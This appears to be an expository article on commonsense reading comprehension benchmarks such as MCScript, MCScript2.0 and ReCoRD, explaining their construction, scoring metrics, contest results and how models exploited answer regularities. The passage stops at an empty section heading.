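# Commonsense Inference Benchmarks for Machine Reading: MCScript, MCScript2.0, ReCoRD and What Their Scores Show

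## How a reading test can ask for what the text leaves out

In a reading comprehension test, a machine answers questions about a text, and researchers score its answers. Commonsense inference benchmarks are reading comprehension tests in which the text alone is not enough to answer the question. The reader must also use knowledge that the writer left out because nearly everyone has it. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, built several of these benchmarks in 2018 and 2019.

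Ostermann, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Commonsense Inference in Natural Language Processing (COIN)*, give a typical item from MCScript2.0, a collection of short stories about everyday activities with questions about them. The narrator loves camping, packs gear and clothing into the car, leaves room for the dog and for whatever friends want to bring, and is ready to go. The question is what they put the drinks in, and the two answer choices are a cooler and a sleeping bag.

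The story doesn't connect the drinks with a cooler. Readers make the connection because they know that people carry drinks in a cooler to keep them cold, and that a sleeping bag is for sleeping in. A machine could reach the answer in several ways. It might combine the story with general knowledge about camping, roughly as a person does. It might have learned from the training questions that "cooler" tends to be right whenever drinks come up. Or it might have processed the same story, or many like it, before the test. A correct answer gets the same score in each case, and much of the research on these benchmarks is an attempt to tell the cases apart.

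### Common sense and scripts

Commonsense inference means working out something the text does not state from knowledge that nearly everyone shares. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1959 that a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) start from this definition in *ReCoRD*, but note that commonsense knowledge is hard to examine directly because it is vast and mostly implicit. They therefore use a narrower definition, in which a machine M with common sense is given a passage p and a set of statements that might follow from it, and should choose the statement c with the highest probability P(c | p, M). In the camping item, the statements would be "they put the drinks in a cooler" and "they put the drinks in a sleeping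 bag". This definition does not specify how the machine arrives at its probabilities, so a machine that had memorised the answer would also satisfy it.

Script knowledge is commonsense knowledge about everyday activities, an idea that Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed in the 1970s. Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019) build on it in *MCScript2.0* and call these activities scenarios. Script knowledge covers the events that usually happen in a scenario, their usual order, and the people and objects involved. In the paper's example, Rachel tells Max that she had dinner at a new Argentinian restaurant and enjoyed a steak, and Max asks what she paid. Rachel has not mentioned paying, but Max assumes she did because paying is one of the events in the scenario of eating in a restaurant.

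Much of common sense is not script knowledge. Everyone knows that planting a tree is easier with a helper, but Ostermann and colleagues do not count this as script knowledge, since it concerns help in general and has little to do with the steps of planting a tree. The distinction matters for scoring because the builders of script-based tests report separate results for text-based and script-based questions. Crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through a website, label a question text-based if they can find the answer in the text and script-based if they have to infer it from script knowledge. The labels reflect what the workers thought they needed, and a machine may well reach the answer to a script-based question by some other route.

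### Answer formats and chance scores

The camping item is multiple choice. A random guesser scores 50% when each question has two answers and 25% when it has four, so the same score can reflect different amounts of knowledge. A system that knew the correct answers to half the questions and guessed the rest would score 75% on a two-answer test. With four answers per question, it would have to know the correct answers to two thirds of the questions to score 75%.

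ReCoRD, a test made from news stories, uses cloze queries, which are sentences with one item removed for the reader to fill in. In one passage, the footballer Diego Forlan announces that he is leaving Atletico Madrid and is set to join Inter Milan, and says that such a chance does not come often at the age of 33. The query quotes someone who is happy with his decision, with an X in place of the speaker's name. The passage does not contain this quotation, but the reader can infer that X is Forlan because people who take a rare opportunity are usually happy about it.

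The candidates in ReCoRD are the names marked in the passage, about 17 per passage in the test set. Random guessing should therefore succeed about 6% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues measured 18.55%, probably because a passage often names the same person several times and each mention counts as correct. Guessing is nearly useless when the answer may be any phrase in the text, as in SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has over 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) reported that random guessing scored 1.3% on it.

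### Accuracy, exact match and F1

For a choice between given answers the usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions that the system gets right. A name or a phrase can be partly right, and for this Rajpurkar and colleagues used two measures that the builders of ReCoRD later took over. Both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the share of predictions identical to a reference answer, meaning an answer that the builders accept as correct. F1 gives credit for shared words. It combines precision, the fraction of the predicted words that occur in the reference, with recall, the fraction of the reference words that occur in the prediction:

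F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose "Diego Forlan" were the only reference for the query above and a system predicted "Forlan". Precision is 1 because the one predicted word occurs in the reference, and recall is 0.5 because the prediction covers one of the two reference words. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is 0. In the real test the short answer scores 1 on both measures, because Zhang and colleagues list both "Diego Forlan" and "Forlan" as references. The F1 for each question is the highest the prediction gets against any reference, and these values are averaged over all questions.

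Partial credit can also go to wrong answers. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that answers "a dog in the garden" when the correct answer is "a cat in the garden". Once the articles are removed, two of the three words match, so precision and recall are both two thirds and F1 is 0.67, the same as for the footballer's surname.

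Exact match is too strict because it counts harmless differences in wording as errors. On SQuAD, people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches came from inessential words. For example, one person chose "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". On ReCoRD, where every answer is a name, people scored nearly the same on both measures, 91.3% and 91.7%.

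### Baselines, human scores and pretrained models

A baseline is a simple or standard system whose score shows how hard a test is. On SQuAD, a program that mostly counts words shared between the question and each sentence reached an F1 of 20%, and a conventional statistical classifier reached 51%.

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of each item, such as the question without the text, to show how much it can score without reading. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, scrambled one part of the data at a time. They paired passages with random questions, or replaced a passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. One of the datasets they tested was the Children's Book Test, which consists of twenty sentences from a children's book and a twenty-first with a word missing. When the missing word was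 a name, a model choosing among ten candidates scored 74.9% on the intact data and 50.6% without a usable passage. When it was a verb, a different model scored slightly higher without the passage than with it.

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested a model on MCScript, the predecessor of MCScript2.0. It got 75.5% with the whole question and 70.9% with only the question's first word, where guessing gives 50%. Most of its score therefore did not depend on what the question was about. The model still had the story and both answers, so this does not show that it could answer without reading the story.

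Human performance on a test depends on who takes it and how the researchers ask them. For MCScript2.0, five student assistants each worked through 60 texts and averaged 97.4%. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowd worker's answer to each question as the prediction and the other workers' answers as the references, so the human score measures how closely people agree on wording.

Many of the scores in this field come from shared tasks, contests in which the organisers give every team the same training questions and score all entries on the same test set. By 2019 the entrants were relying on pretraining, which means training a model on large amounts of general text before it sees the task. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on the task's own examples. Pretraining can supply everyday knowledge that no training question contains, but it also risks contamination,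 which occurs when the text a model was trained on includes test material. Some teams added a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as pairs of concepts joined by a relation. For example, an entry might join "cooler" to "cold drinks" by the relation "used for". ConceptNet is a large knowledge graph of everyday facts.

### Why researchers wanted new tests

Tests of common sense existed before 2018. In the Winograd Schema Challenge (2011), a machine must decide which noun a pronoun refers to in sentences where the choice takes common sense. MCTest (2013) has 660 short stories that a seven-year-old could understand, with four questions per story and four answer choices per question. In the Story Cloze Test (2016), a machine chooses between two endings for a five-sentence story.

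MCTest was too small for training neural networks. The sets that followed were large enough, but their designs limited the role of outside knowledge. For the CNN/Daily Mail set, researchers at DeepMind took news articles that came with bullet-point summaries, removed a name from a bullet point, and had the system find it in the article. They also replaced every name with a numbered marker so that a system could not use what it had learned elsewhere about the people involved. In SQuAD, the answer is always a stretch of text from the passage. By one standard both designs worked, because systems needed both the passage and the question. Kaushik and Lipton found that a model's accuracy on the CNN part fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without the passage and to 38.3% without the question. On SQuAD, F1 fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the passage and to 14.8% without the question.

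Systems did not need to understand very much to answer the CNN/Daily Mail questions. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. In 13, the words around the gap also appeared next to the right name in the article. In 41, a single sentence paraphrased the question, and in 19, a partial clue such as a shared word was enough. Only 2 required several sentences. The other 25 contained processing errors or were too hard or ambiguous for people. The sample is small, but a classifier with eight hand-made features also beat the neural networks that DeepMind had published with the dataset, which supports the same conclusion.

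SQuAD has a similar problem. Sugawara and colleagues found that for 76.3% of its questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question, although the average paragraph has about five sentences. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, exploited this kind of weakness by adding a distracting sentence to each paragraph, which lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75% to 36%.

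Zhang and colleagues cite this line of work as their reason for building ReCoRD. They thought existing sets lacked questions that take common sense, or several sentences of the passage, to answer. But such questions rely on outside knowledge, which brings back the problem that the numbered markers were meant to remove. Who-did-What, another cloze test built from news, keeps the real names and offers three or four candidates per question. Kaushik and Lipton got 52.2% on it without a usable question and 67.0% with one, and they suspect that their models had memorised facts about particular people. Hiding words cannot solve this problem in a test of common sense, because people need those words too. If a numbered marker replaced "cooler" in the camping item, no person could say where the drinks go.

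## MCScript and the SemEval-2018 shared task

MCScript was the first reading comprehension test designed around script knowledge. It consists of 2,119 short stories about 110 scenarios, with 13,939 questions that have two answer choices each. A group at Saarland University built it with crowd workers and ran a contest on it in 2018 at SemEval, a yearly workshop where research teams compete on language tasks. The leading systems answered 84% of the questions correctly. One team found that a model could answer 73% correctly without seeing the stories.

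### Collecting questions without a story

Ostermann, Modi and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that a story alone would not answer, but found them hard to collect. *MCScript* describes three pilot studies. In the first, people read a story and wrote questions about it, and too many of the questions and answers reused the story's words. In the second, the researchers paired questions written for one story with another story about the same scenario. More of these needed inference, but most made no sense because they asked about details of the original story. In the third, the question writers saw no story and knew only the scenario, such as eating in a restaurant. Their questions suited many stories about that scenario, and a story did not have to contain the answer. The researchers used this method for the full dataset.

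Workers wrote about 20 stories per scenario, describing the activity "as if explaining it to a child", which made the stories simple and explicit. Separately, ten workers per scenario wrote 15 questions each, imagining that they had told a child a story about the activity and wanted to check that the child had understood it. Three questions had to be about time, three about people or details, and three about how or why something happened. The other six were up to the writer. For each story, the builders then drew 15 questions at random from those written for its scenario.

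This procedure reuses questions. For each scenario, ten writers produce 15 questions each, 150 in total, while 20 stories with 15 questions each need 300. Each question was therefore used with two stories on average, not counting cases where two writers thought of the same question.

Random pairing also produced many questions that did not fit their story. Five workers judged each pair, labelling the question as text-based, script-based, sensible but impossible to answer, or nonsense. A label counted only if at least three workers agreed. Of the pairs with such a majority, 52% were answerable. After a manual check, 13,939 questions remained, of which 3,827 (27.4%) were script-based. In one story, for example, the narrator goes to a sauna after a workout and stays "for only about ten minutes". How long they stayed is a text-based question. Where they sat, with "on a bench" and "on the floor"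 as the choices, is a script-based question because the story doesn't mention a bench.

Workers who judged a question answerable also wrote one correct and one incorrect answer, giving three to five candidates of each kind. The correct candidate that shared the fewest words with the story became the correct answer, so that matching words would not be enough to find it. The same rule produced implausible incorrect answers, so the incorrect answer that workers had written most often was used instead. This probably favoured stock phrases.

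Two trained annotators agreed with the answer key on 98.2% of the test questions. A program that picks the answer that shares the most words with the story scored 54.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The strongest original baseline was the attentive reader, a neural network that learns which parts of a story to weight most heavily for a given question. It scored 72.0%, only 1.8 points more than a simpler network that averages over the words of each text and so ignores their order.

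The attentive reader did better on script-based questions (75.2%) than on text-based ones (70.9%), which surprised the dataset's builders. They suggested that many script-based questions have a typical answer within a scenario, whatever the story says, and that the network had memorised these answers. Its attention weights showed that in most cases it did not focus on the relevant part of the story, even when the answer appeared there word for word.

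### The contest

The organisers gave the teams 9,731 questions for training and 1,411 for development, which is the tuning of a system before the final test. The test set had 2,797 questions. The organisers kept all the stories about five of the scenarios for the test set, so that a system could not do well on those by memorising the training scenarios. They also supplied collections of step-by-step descriptions of everyday activities and encouraged teams to use them.

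Twenty-four teams entered, and 11 of them described their systems. Ostermann, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 11*, report these scores for the 11 teams and two of the baselines, in percent:

| System | All questions | Commonsense (script-based) | Text-based | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanfudao | 84 | 82 | 85 | 79 |
| MITRE | 82 | 79 | 83 | 78 |
| Jiangnan | 81 | 80 | 81 | 75 |
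| ELiRF-UPV | 75 | 82 | 73 | 70 |
| YNU Deep | 75 | 79 | 73 | 66 |
| ZMU | 74 | 80 | 72 | 66 |
| ECNU | 73 | 77 | 72 | 69 |
| YNU AI1799 | 72 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
| YNU-HPCC | 71 | 78 | 69 | 64 |
| CSReader | 63 | 64 | 63 | 59 |
| IUCM | 61 | 54 | 64 | 58 |
| Attentive reader (baseline) | 72 | 75 | 71 | 69 |
| Sliding window (baseline) | 55 | 53 | 56 | 52 |
| People | 98 | | | |

Yuanfudao, the team of a Chinese education company, leads this table with 83.95%. But a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK came first among all 24 entrants with 84.13%, or five more correct answers. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2018) report in *HFL-RC System at SemEval-2018 Task 11* that the winning system used no external knowledge such as scripts. It combined seven copies of a neural network that compares the story, the question and the answers with one another. One small addition,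 a feature that counts partial matches such as "dirt" and "dirty", raised accuracy by one to two points.

Seven of the 11 systems in the table did better on commonsense questions than on text-based ones, two of them by nine points. One would expect the reverse if the commonsense questions were harder. The top three teams' lead came almost entirely from text-based questions. ELiRF-UPV, in fourth place, matched Yuanfudao's 82% on commonsense questions but trailed it by 12 points on text-based ones. So the questions meant to measure common sense did little to separate the good systems from the middling ones.

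Every system scored lower on the held-out scenarios, by three to nine points. Memorising the training scenarios probably explains some of this drop, but it can't explain all of it, because the sliding window baseline also lost three points. That baseline learns nothing from the training questions and picks the answer most similar to some ten-word stretch of the story. The held-out questions may have been a little harder. The best systems still got 78% or 79% of them right.

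### TriAN and the value of ConceptNet

Yuanfudao's system, TriAN, was one of only three in the table that used a collection of commonsense knowledge. *Yuanfudao at SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes how TriAN represents each word as a list of numbers. Most of these come from GloVe, a public set of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. Others encode the word's part of speech, how common it is in English, and whether it also occurs in the question or answer.

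At this stage, the system checks whether ConceptNet links each word in the story to any word in the question or the answer. If it does, the system represents the type of link, such as "used for", as ten more numbers attached to that word. If there are several types of link, it picks one at random. The system does not reason with the facts in ConceptNet, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it has no explicit component for doing so.

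The "three-way" part of the name (Three-way Attentive Network) refers to attention, a mechanism that relates the words of one text to those of another. For a word u and a text with words v₁ to vₙ, the network computes a weight αᵢ for each vᵢ that reflects how well it matches u, and then takes the weighted average Σ αᵢvᵢ. TriAN does this for story words over the question, for answer words over the story, and for answer words over the question. It then condenses the story, the question and the answer into single vectors p, q and a, and scores the answer as

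y = σ(pᵀW₃a + qᵀW₄a)

where W₃ and W₄ are tables of weights that the network learns and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The first term compares the answer with the story and the second compares it with the question. The second term gives the system a fairly direct way to learn which answers tend to go with which questions.

Before training on MCScript, the team pretrained the network on RACE, a set of nearly 100,000 questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils. They then measured each component's contribution by retraining without it, a method called ablation. A single TriAN network scored 81.94% on the test set. Without the pretraining it scored 80.51%, a loss of 1.4 points. Without ConceptNet it scored 81.08%, a loss of 0.9 points on the test set and 1.1 on the development set. Leaving out the part-of-speech information lowered the score by 0.7 points. With all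 three kinds of attention removed, the network still reached 80.65%. Averaging the predictions of nine networks with different random starting points, a standard technique, added two points, more than any of these components, and gave the official score of 83.95%.

A network that the team trained only on RACE got 64.28% on MCScript. RACE's exam questions are harder and more varied, but training on them led to a lower score than training on MCScript's own 9,731 questions. Everyday stories may require a different kind of knowledge from exam texts, or MCScript's questions may have regularities that a system can learn only from them.

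In a blog post about the workshop, the developers of ConceptNet (2018) presented Yuanfudao's result as evidence that knowledge graphs are useful. They have an interest in that conclusion, and the evidence is weak. The gain was about one point, while TriAN scored 14 points below people, and the team that came first overall did not use ConceptNet. The developers also wrote that about half of the answers require common sense, but the share is 27.4% according to the workers' labels.

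The other teams' results also suggest that adding commonsense knowledge helped little. ELiRF-UPV used word vectors derived from ConceptNet and tied for the best score on commonsense questions, but ZMU came within two points of that score with ordinary word vectors. IUCM used the step-by-step descriptions of activities and reported a gain of at most 0.3 points from them. CSReader tried a similar collection and saw no improvement.

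### MITRE's logistic regression

The team from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, came second with a system that used no source of commonsense knowledge. They described it in *MITRE at SemEval-2018 Task 11: Commonsense Reasoning without Commonsense Knowledge* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2018). The team had sorted a sample of the training questions by the kind of inference they needed and concluded that a system would not need outside data, for instance about physical properties.

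MITRE's entry combined two neural networks with a logistic regression, a much simpler model that the team had built as a baseline. The logistic regression described each answer by a list of features, multiplied each feature by a weight learned from the training data, and added up the results. A higher total meant a higher estimated probability that the answer was correct. For each question, the model chose whichever of the two answers had the higher probability.

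Some of its features are counts. The most influential is the number of words that the answer shares with the story, with a weight of +1.28 per word, and the second is the length of the answer in words, with a weight of −0.56. Together, these weights favour answers made up mostly of words from the story. The builders had tried to prevent this by choosing correct answers with little overlap, but they did not fully succeed. Every word of the correct answer occurs in the story in 23.7% of the development questions, compared with 13.7% for the wrong answer.

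The remaining features record each word in the answer, each word that the story and the answer share, and each pairing of a question word with an answer word. Many of these features do not depend on the story. An answer that contains "narrator" gets +1.98, and another +1.12 if the question contains "who", while an answer that contains "friend" gets −1.97. If a question asks who did something and the choices are "the narrator" and "a friend", the first leads by about five points before the model takes the story into account. This works because the stories are in the first person and many of the "who" questions are about the person telling them. "Who" questions were also the easiest type for Yuanfudao, which got 93% of them right but only 76% of yes/no questions.

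Other weights follow the same pattern. "Yes" raises an answer's score (+1.85) and "hour" lowers it (−1.09). The combination of "long" in the question and "not" in the answer, as in "not very long", has a weight of +2.10.

MITRE's logistic regression scored 79.66% on the test set, which would have placed it fourth in the table on its own. It used only words from the training set, along with a program that strips word endings and a list of three words to ignore ("a", "an" and "the"). MITRE's two neural networks, which were far more elaborate and used word vectors from Twitter and Google News, scored 80.23% and 80.12%. All three models combined scored 82.27%.

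### How much of the score needs the story

MITRE also trained two partial-input baselines and tested them on the development set. One used only the two answers and got 71.9% right. The other used the question and answers but not the story, and got 73.2%. The best single neural network, which used all three, scored 81.9%.

Guessing gives 50%, so the full network gained 31.9 points over chance. The model given only the question and answers gained 23.2 points, or 73% of that, and the model given only the answers gained 21.9, or 69%. By this measure, the story accounts for just over a quarter of the full network's gain and the question for about 4%.

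The models in this comparison differ in design as well as input. The partial-input baselines were plain recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, while the full network also had attention and word-overlap features. The simpler design often did no better with the story than without it, so a different choice of models could have produced a different percentage.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, avoided this problem by using the same model throughout, BERT, a large neural network that Google had pretrained on general text. They fine-tuned it on MCScript, first with complete items and then with parts of the items missing.

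| What the model had | Merkhofer and colleagues, development set | Si and colleagues, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| Question and answers | 73.2% | 76.8% |
| Story, question and answers | 81.9% | 87.7% |
| Share of the gain over chance without a story | 73% | 71% |

The two results are close, but Si and colleagues removed the stories only from the training data and tested the model on complete items. Their figure therefore shows how much a model can learn about MCScript without training on stories, which is not quite the same as its score when it has no story to read. The mismatch between training and testing could have raised or lowered the score.

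They also trained BERT on stories with the words in random order. It scored 86.5%, about one point below its normal result, so its score depended little on the stories' word order.

A further experiment suggests that BERT was matching words. Si and colleagues took the normally trained model and added a scrambled string to the end of each test story, made from the words of the question and the wrong answer. In one story the narrator wakes at 7:00 and the wrong answer is 9:00, so the added gibberish contains a 9. Accuracy fell from 87.7% to 36.2%. When they instead replaced the wrong answer with a scrambled sentence from the story, accuracy fell to 14.5%. Some of this drop may come from the strangeness of the input, since the model had never had to reject a scrambled answer in training. But a model that was merely confused would score near 50%, the level of guessing. Scores this far below 50%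 mean that the model was tending to choose the answer with more words from the story.

Later models scored even higher. The highest score was 95.8%, which *MMM* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2019) reported for a system based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

Sugawara and colleagues, whose model lost less than five points on MCScript when it saw only the first word of each question, also measured how often the answer is in the story sentence that most resembles the question. This was true of only 17.7% of MCScript's questions, compared with 76.3% of SQuAD's, so MCScript's builders had succeeded in this respect. The researchers then picked out a "hard" subset of questions that their model got wrong when it saw only the first two words of the question and whose answer was not in the most similar sentence. These were 27.1% of the total, and the model scored 28.7% on them with the full question. Much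 of that low score comes from the selection, because the model had already got these questions wrong with nearly the same input.

Their hand-check of 60 questions is small but more informative. They judged that 11 of the 30 questions that were hard for the model needed outside knowledge, against 6 of the 30 easy ones. Weighted by the size of the two groups, this comes to about a quarter of all questions, close to the crowd workers' 27.4%. But 14 of the 30 hard questions needed only word matching, so questions that were hard for the model often didn't require common sense.

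### Standardised answers

Much of the test can be solved without the stories because of how the builders collected the questions. In their 2019 paper on MCScript2.0, Ostermann and colleagues trace the problem to the decision not to show the question writers a story. People who know only the scenario ask about its general features, and the answers hardly vary. The answer to "Where did they wash their hair?" is almost always "in the shower", and scrambled eggs are made "on the stove". The researchers call these standardised answers.

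Questions about duration are similar. In the contest report, Ostermann and colleagues give the example of how long it took to pump up the tyres, with the choices "just a few minutes" and "a few hours". Few of the stories cover a long time, so the shorter time is nearly always right. Such questions were common among the 19.3% of test questions that every system answered correctly, as were text-based questions whose answer appears word for word in the story. Only 1% of the questions were missed by every system, and most of these involved counting or a difficult judgement of plausibility.

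Repeated questions also made the task easier. Merkhofer and colleagues noticed that many questions recur across stories, as one would expect if each question was paired with two stories on average. The dataset's builders made sure that no story appeared in both the training and test sets, but they did not do the same for questions. For the 105 scenarios that were not held out, a test question could therefore have already appeared in training, with a different story and quite possibly the same answer.

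The organisers read the results more favourably. They thought outside knowledge did help, and suggested that it helped so little because the stories were relatively easy and systems could learn some common sense directly from them. The second reason has some merit. The training set has about 14 stories per scenario, which gives a system plenty of opportunity to learn, for example, that people wash their hair in the shower, and that is real common-sense knowledge.

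However, the partial-input results are hard to reconcile with this account. MITRE's two baselines had no access to the stories, and one of them was given only the answers, without the questions. Its score of 71.9% doesn't show whether it learned that short durations are more plausible than long ones, which is arguably common sense, or learned which phrases crowd workers use when they make up wrong answers.

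A score of 79% on the held-out scenarios is also compatible with both readings. These scenarios would expose a system that had memorised facts about particular activities, but "the narrator" and "a few minutes" are good answers for almost any activity, including those not seen in training.

The Saarland group later checked whether script knowledge would have helped with the questions these regularities did not solve. They examined 50 development questions that a logistic regression like MITRE's had answered wrongly, and found script knowledge only marginally relevant to more than 90% of them. Even the questions a simple model got wrong mostly did not test what MCScript was meant to test. The group went on to build MCScript2.0, in which the questions are about sentences deleted from the stories.

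## MCScript2.0: questions about deleted sentences

Ostermann (2020), in *Script Knowledge for Natural Language Understanding*, writes that MCScript2.0 was built because teams in the 2018 contest had done well on MCScript without script knowledge. Questions written by people who could see the story had stayed too close to it, and questions written from only the name of a scenario had been too general.

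For MCScript2.0, released in June 2019, Ostermann and colleagues showed workers a story and had them write questions about one sentence in it. The researchers then deleted that sentence, so people and machines answer the questions from the rest of the story.

### Choosing the sentences and writing the questions

The researchers reused MCScript's 2,119 stories and collected 1,800 new ones, 20 for each of 90 new scenarios, for a total of 3,919 stories about 200 scenarios. They took some of the new scenarios from existing collections of scripts and a large collection of blog stories, and added others that resembled or extended the old ones. The writers got much the same instruction as for MCScript, to tell the story as if talking to a child.

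The researchers picked every fourth sentence of each story as a target. They accepted only sentences with at least two noun phrases and fewer than 20 tokens (words and punctuation marks), to avoid those with too much or too little content. Each story had two targets on average.

At first, workers saw the target sentences highlighted and could ask anything about them, but many of their questions were too general or made no sense. Workers were then told what each question should ask about. A program that analyses grammar extracted the noun phrases and verb phrases from each target sentence. Noun phrases usually name a scenario's participants (its people and objects), while verb phrases describe its events. Some workers received the noun phrases and, for each one, wrote a question that it would answer. Others received the verb phrases and wrote questions about time, such as when the event happened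 or how long it took.

The researchers explained the job with a story about a camping trip, in which the target sentence mentions pitching the tent and making a fire to cook dinner. Their sample questions were "When did they pitch the tent?" for the verb phrase "pitching the tent" and "What did they light to make dinner?" for the noun phrase "a fire". They warned workers that "What did they make?" would be too general, and asked them to repeat the relevant details in the question so that a child would have a chance of finding the answer.

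Workers could not ask yes/no questions, which had made up 29% of MCScript. They wrote 42,132 questions, nearly 11 per story.

### Labels, answers and counts

After deleting the target sentences, the researchers gave each question and its shortened story to five workers. They used the same four labels as for MCScript and knew they might need common sense. Workers who thought a question was answerable wrote a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one. Workers who rejected it had to write a different question, so rejecting a question saved no effort.

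The researchers kept a question if at least three of the five workers thought it answerable. If those workers disagreed over whether the answer was in the text and neither label got three votes, the researchers gave the question a new label, text-or-script. They discarded 8,242 questions that had no clear majority.

Four student assistants then checked the data by hand. They deleted 3,388 questions that were duplicates or made no sense, and 152 incoherent stories along with their questions. They also replaced 1,620 correct and 2,977 incorrect answers that they judged inappropriate.

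| Label | Questions before the check | Questions in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Script-based | 12,433 | 9,935 |
| Text-based | 9,357 | 7,908 |
| Text-or-script | 2,403 | 1,978 |
| Impossible to answer | 6,457 | 0 |
| Nonsense | 3,240 | 0 |

The final set has 19,821 questions on 3,487 stories. Half of the questions are script-based, compared with 27.4% in MCScript. The method also produced a larger share of answerable questions, 71% of those with a clear label, up from 52%, presumably because each question writer had read the story. But 10% of the final questions are text-or-script, so workers often found it unclear whether the story stated the answer or the reader had to supply it.

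The researchers divided the questions into 14,191 for training, 2,020 for development and 3,610 for testing. As before, the stories about five scenarios appear only in the test set.

### Adversarial filtering

Each question now had three to five correct and three to five incorrect answers, and the researchers needed one of each. To choose the correct answer, they merged near-identical candidates and took the most common one. In MCScript they had instead taken the candidate that shared the fewest words with the story.

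MCScript2.0 used adversarial filtering to choose the incorrect answer to each question. This method builds a test by keeping the items that a chosen model gets wrong, or the wrong answers it mistakes for correct ones. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. They had a language model write 1,023 possible endings for each video caption. They then trained four small models to spot the machine-written endings by their style, such as length or typical words, and repeatedly replaced the endings that were easy to spot. Over many rounds, the models' combined accuracy fell from around 60% to nearly chance.

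Ostermann and colleagues adapted this to a much smaller supply of wrong answers, all of them written by people. Their filter was a copy of MITRE's logistic regression, which works from surface features such as the length of an answer and the words it shares with the story. Call the wrong answers to question i aᵢ,₀, aᵢ,₁ and so on, and let sᵢ be the number of the one currently in use. The procedure is:

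1. Choose sᵢ at random for every question.
2. Set aside all the questions on 250 of the stories. Train the classifier on the remaining questions, each with its correct answer and its current wrong answer.
3. For each question set aside, use the classifier to estimate how likely each of its wrong answers is to be correct. Switch to the most likely one: sᵢ = argmaxⱼ P(aᵢ,ⱼ is correct).
4. Do the same with the next 250 stories, until every story has had its turn.
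5. Go through the whole dataset again, and stop when a pass changes no more than 50 answers.

The classifier never trains on the questions whose answers it is about to change. If it did, it would already have learned that their current wrong answers were wrong, and the swaps would depend on what it had memorized. The researchers repeat the process because each round of swaps removes patterns that the classifier had relied on, and the new answers may contain others. Most of the effect came in the first pass, which brought the classifier's accuracy close to 50%.

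An item about baking a cake shows the kind of wrong answer that remains in the dataset. The people in the story gather the ingredients, preheat the oven, prepare the batter and pour it into a pan. After baking the cake for the time given in the recipe, they push a knife into the centre and decide it is ready to eat. The question asks when they put the pan in the oven and baked it according to the instructions, and the choices are "after eating the cake" and "after mixing the batter". No remaining sentence mentions putting the pan in the oven, but a reader who knows how people bake will know that this happens after the batter is mixed.

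MITRE's two most influential features don't help here, because both answers are four words long and each shares one noun with the story, which mentions both the cake and the batter. If a worker had also suggested "next week" as a wrong answer, the classifier would probably have rated it less likely to be correct, since it shares no words with this part of the story, and the filter would have chosen "after eating the cake" instead.

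The item still takes less script knowledge than it seems to. The story describes baking the cake before finding it ready to eat, so a system that followed the order of events in the text could rule out the wrong answer. Another question on the same story asks whether they put the cake mix or the utensils in the oven. The utensils appear in the story, but the order of events doesn't help with this question, so the reader has to know what belongs in an oven.

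### What the models and the people scored

Ostermann and colleagues tested the logistic regression, the attentive reader and TriAN, the system that Yuanfudao had entered in the 2018 contest. They used a single TriAN network without the extra pretraining on exam questions, but with its ConceptNet links. They ran the same three models on MCScript, apart from the attentive reader, whose scores they took from the contest report. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly:

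| | MCScript: all | Script-based | Text-based | MCScript2.0: all | Script-based | Text-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79 | 76 | 81 | 61 | 56 | 67 |
| Attentive reader | 72 | 75 | 71 | 65 | 63 | 68 |
| TriAN | 80 | 79 | 81 | 72 | 67 | 78 |
| People | 98 | | | 97 | | |

On MCScript2.0, all three models do worse on script-based questions than on text-based ones, by 11 points for the logistic regression and TriAN and by five for the attentive reader. On MCScript the gaps were small, and the attentive reader did better on script-based questions. The new collection method worked in the sense that the workers' labels now correspond to a difference in difficulty.

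TriAN leads the attentive reader by ten points on text-based questions but by only four on script-based ones. The researchers conclude that ConceptNet alone does not supply the knowledge that script-based questions need. That seems right, but they did not run TriAN without ConceptNet, so it's unclear how much ConceptNet contributed.

All three models did worse on the scenarios missing from the training set. TriAN scored 67.3% on these questions, against 71.5% overall, according to Ostermann and colleagues' report on the 2019 contest that used MCScript2.0. The attentive reader fell from 65.1% to 61.9%, and the logistic regression from 60.8% to 54.4%, not far above guessing. Most of what the logistic regression had learned was therefore little help with unfamiliar activities.

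The human score is the average of five student assistants, who each read 60 stories. All five read the same 20 of these stories, and on those, pairs of students gave the same answer 96.3% of the time on average. The paper doesn't report separate human scores for script-based questions. But these make up half of the set, so even if the students had made all their mistakes on them, they would still have got about 95% of them right, compared with 67% for TriAN.

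### Why the scores fell

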